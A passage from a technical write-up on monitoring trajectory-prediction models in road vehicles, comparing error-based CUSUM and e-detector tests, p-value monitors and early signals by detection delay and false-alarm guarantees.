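where $m$ is the highest acceptable average loss and $\lambda$ controls how strongly the test reacts. If the average loss at each step, given everything seen before, is at most $m$, the expression in the outer brackets averages at most 1. The proof for CUSUM then applies, and the MTFA is at least $e^b$ steps whatever the shape of the error distribution. With $m = 0.2$ (2 metres), $\lambda = 2$ and a threshold of 7, constant errors of 3.74 metres would trigger an alarm after 24 steps. Varying errors with the same average would take longer. Since the best $\lambda$ depends on the unknown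 change, *Sequential change-point detection* (2022) explains how to average several detectors without losing the guarantee.

The guarantee no longer depends on a correct $f$, but overlapping forecasts can still break it. After one large error, the expected value of the next error can exceed $m$ even in normal traffic. The designer therefore still has to check the mean time to false alarm (MTFA) on continuous drives.

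### Which monitor to use

| Method | What it needs | First signal | False-alarm guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble or dropout | several copies or runs | at once | none |
| Feature density or estimated error | encoder features | at once | none |
| Forecasting the past | encoder and a new decoder | at once | none |
| p-values with CUSUM | any score and calibration data | depends on the score | MTFA, if p-values are independent |
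| Cost monitor | sampled forecasts, planner's costs | within the horizon | sampling error only |
| CUSUM on errors | outputs and a correct $f$ | after the horizon | MTFA, if errors are independent |
| E-detector on errors | outputs and a limit on average loss | after the horizon | MTFA, if the limit holds at every step |

A team that buys its predictor from a supplier and can't see inside it is limited mainly to error monitoring, p-values on the sensor input and, if the predictor generates several futures, the cost monitor. If the team must also justify a false alarm rate in a safety case, an e-detector on capped errors requires the fewest assumptions about their distribution. A team with access to the encoder should add the error-estimating network, which takes 0.09 milliseconds per forecast and finds bad forecasts far better than feature density does. An ensemble is hard to justify for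 monitoring alone, but a vehicle that already runs one for accuracy can use the spread of its forecasts without running extra models.

If the response must come within three seconds, only signals available before the full prediction error is known can help. None of these signals has been shown to have a false alarm rate suitable for a road vehicle, so they should trigger only mild responses, such as leaving a longer gap to the car ahead.

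An early signal can also speed up the error monitor. At each step, the designer adds the newest early score to the newest error score, which comes from a forecast made three seconds earlier, and runs CUSUM on the sum. The table uses the threshold of 16.5, set for one false alarm in 100 hours with 20 road users at two steps per second. It assumes that the early score has a KL divergence of 0.31 and that all scores are independent.

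| KL divergence of the errors | Errors alone | Early score alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.98 | 7 s | 27 s | 6 s |
| 0.20 | 44 s | 27 s | 17 s |

The combination helps a great deal when the errors change slightly, but little when they change sharply. The errors changed slightly on the Shifts dataset, so slight changes may be more common.

The combined test works only if both signals respond to the change. Suppose traffic looks familiar while the forecasts go wrong, as in the debris case, and the errors have a divergence of 0.20. The early score then falls by 0.31 per step, which outweighs the rise of 0.20 from the errors, so the combined test misses a lasting change that the errors alone would reveal. Running a separate error test as well would catch this change and raises both thresholds by only 0.7. The reverse case, an unfamiliar road with good forecasts, is harder to fix. The combined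 score can drift up by about 0.1 per step and cause a false alarm after about 80 seconds, so a new city may produce mild alarms until someone adds its traffic to the calibration data.
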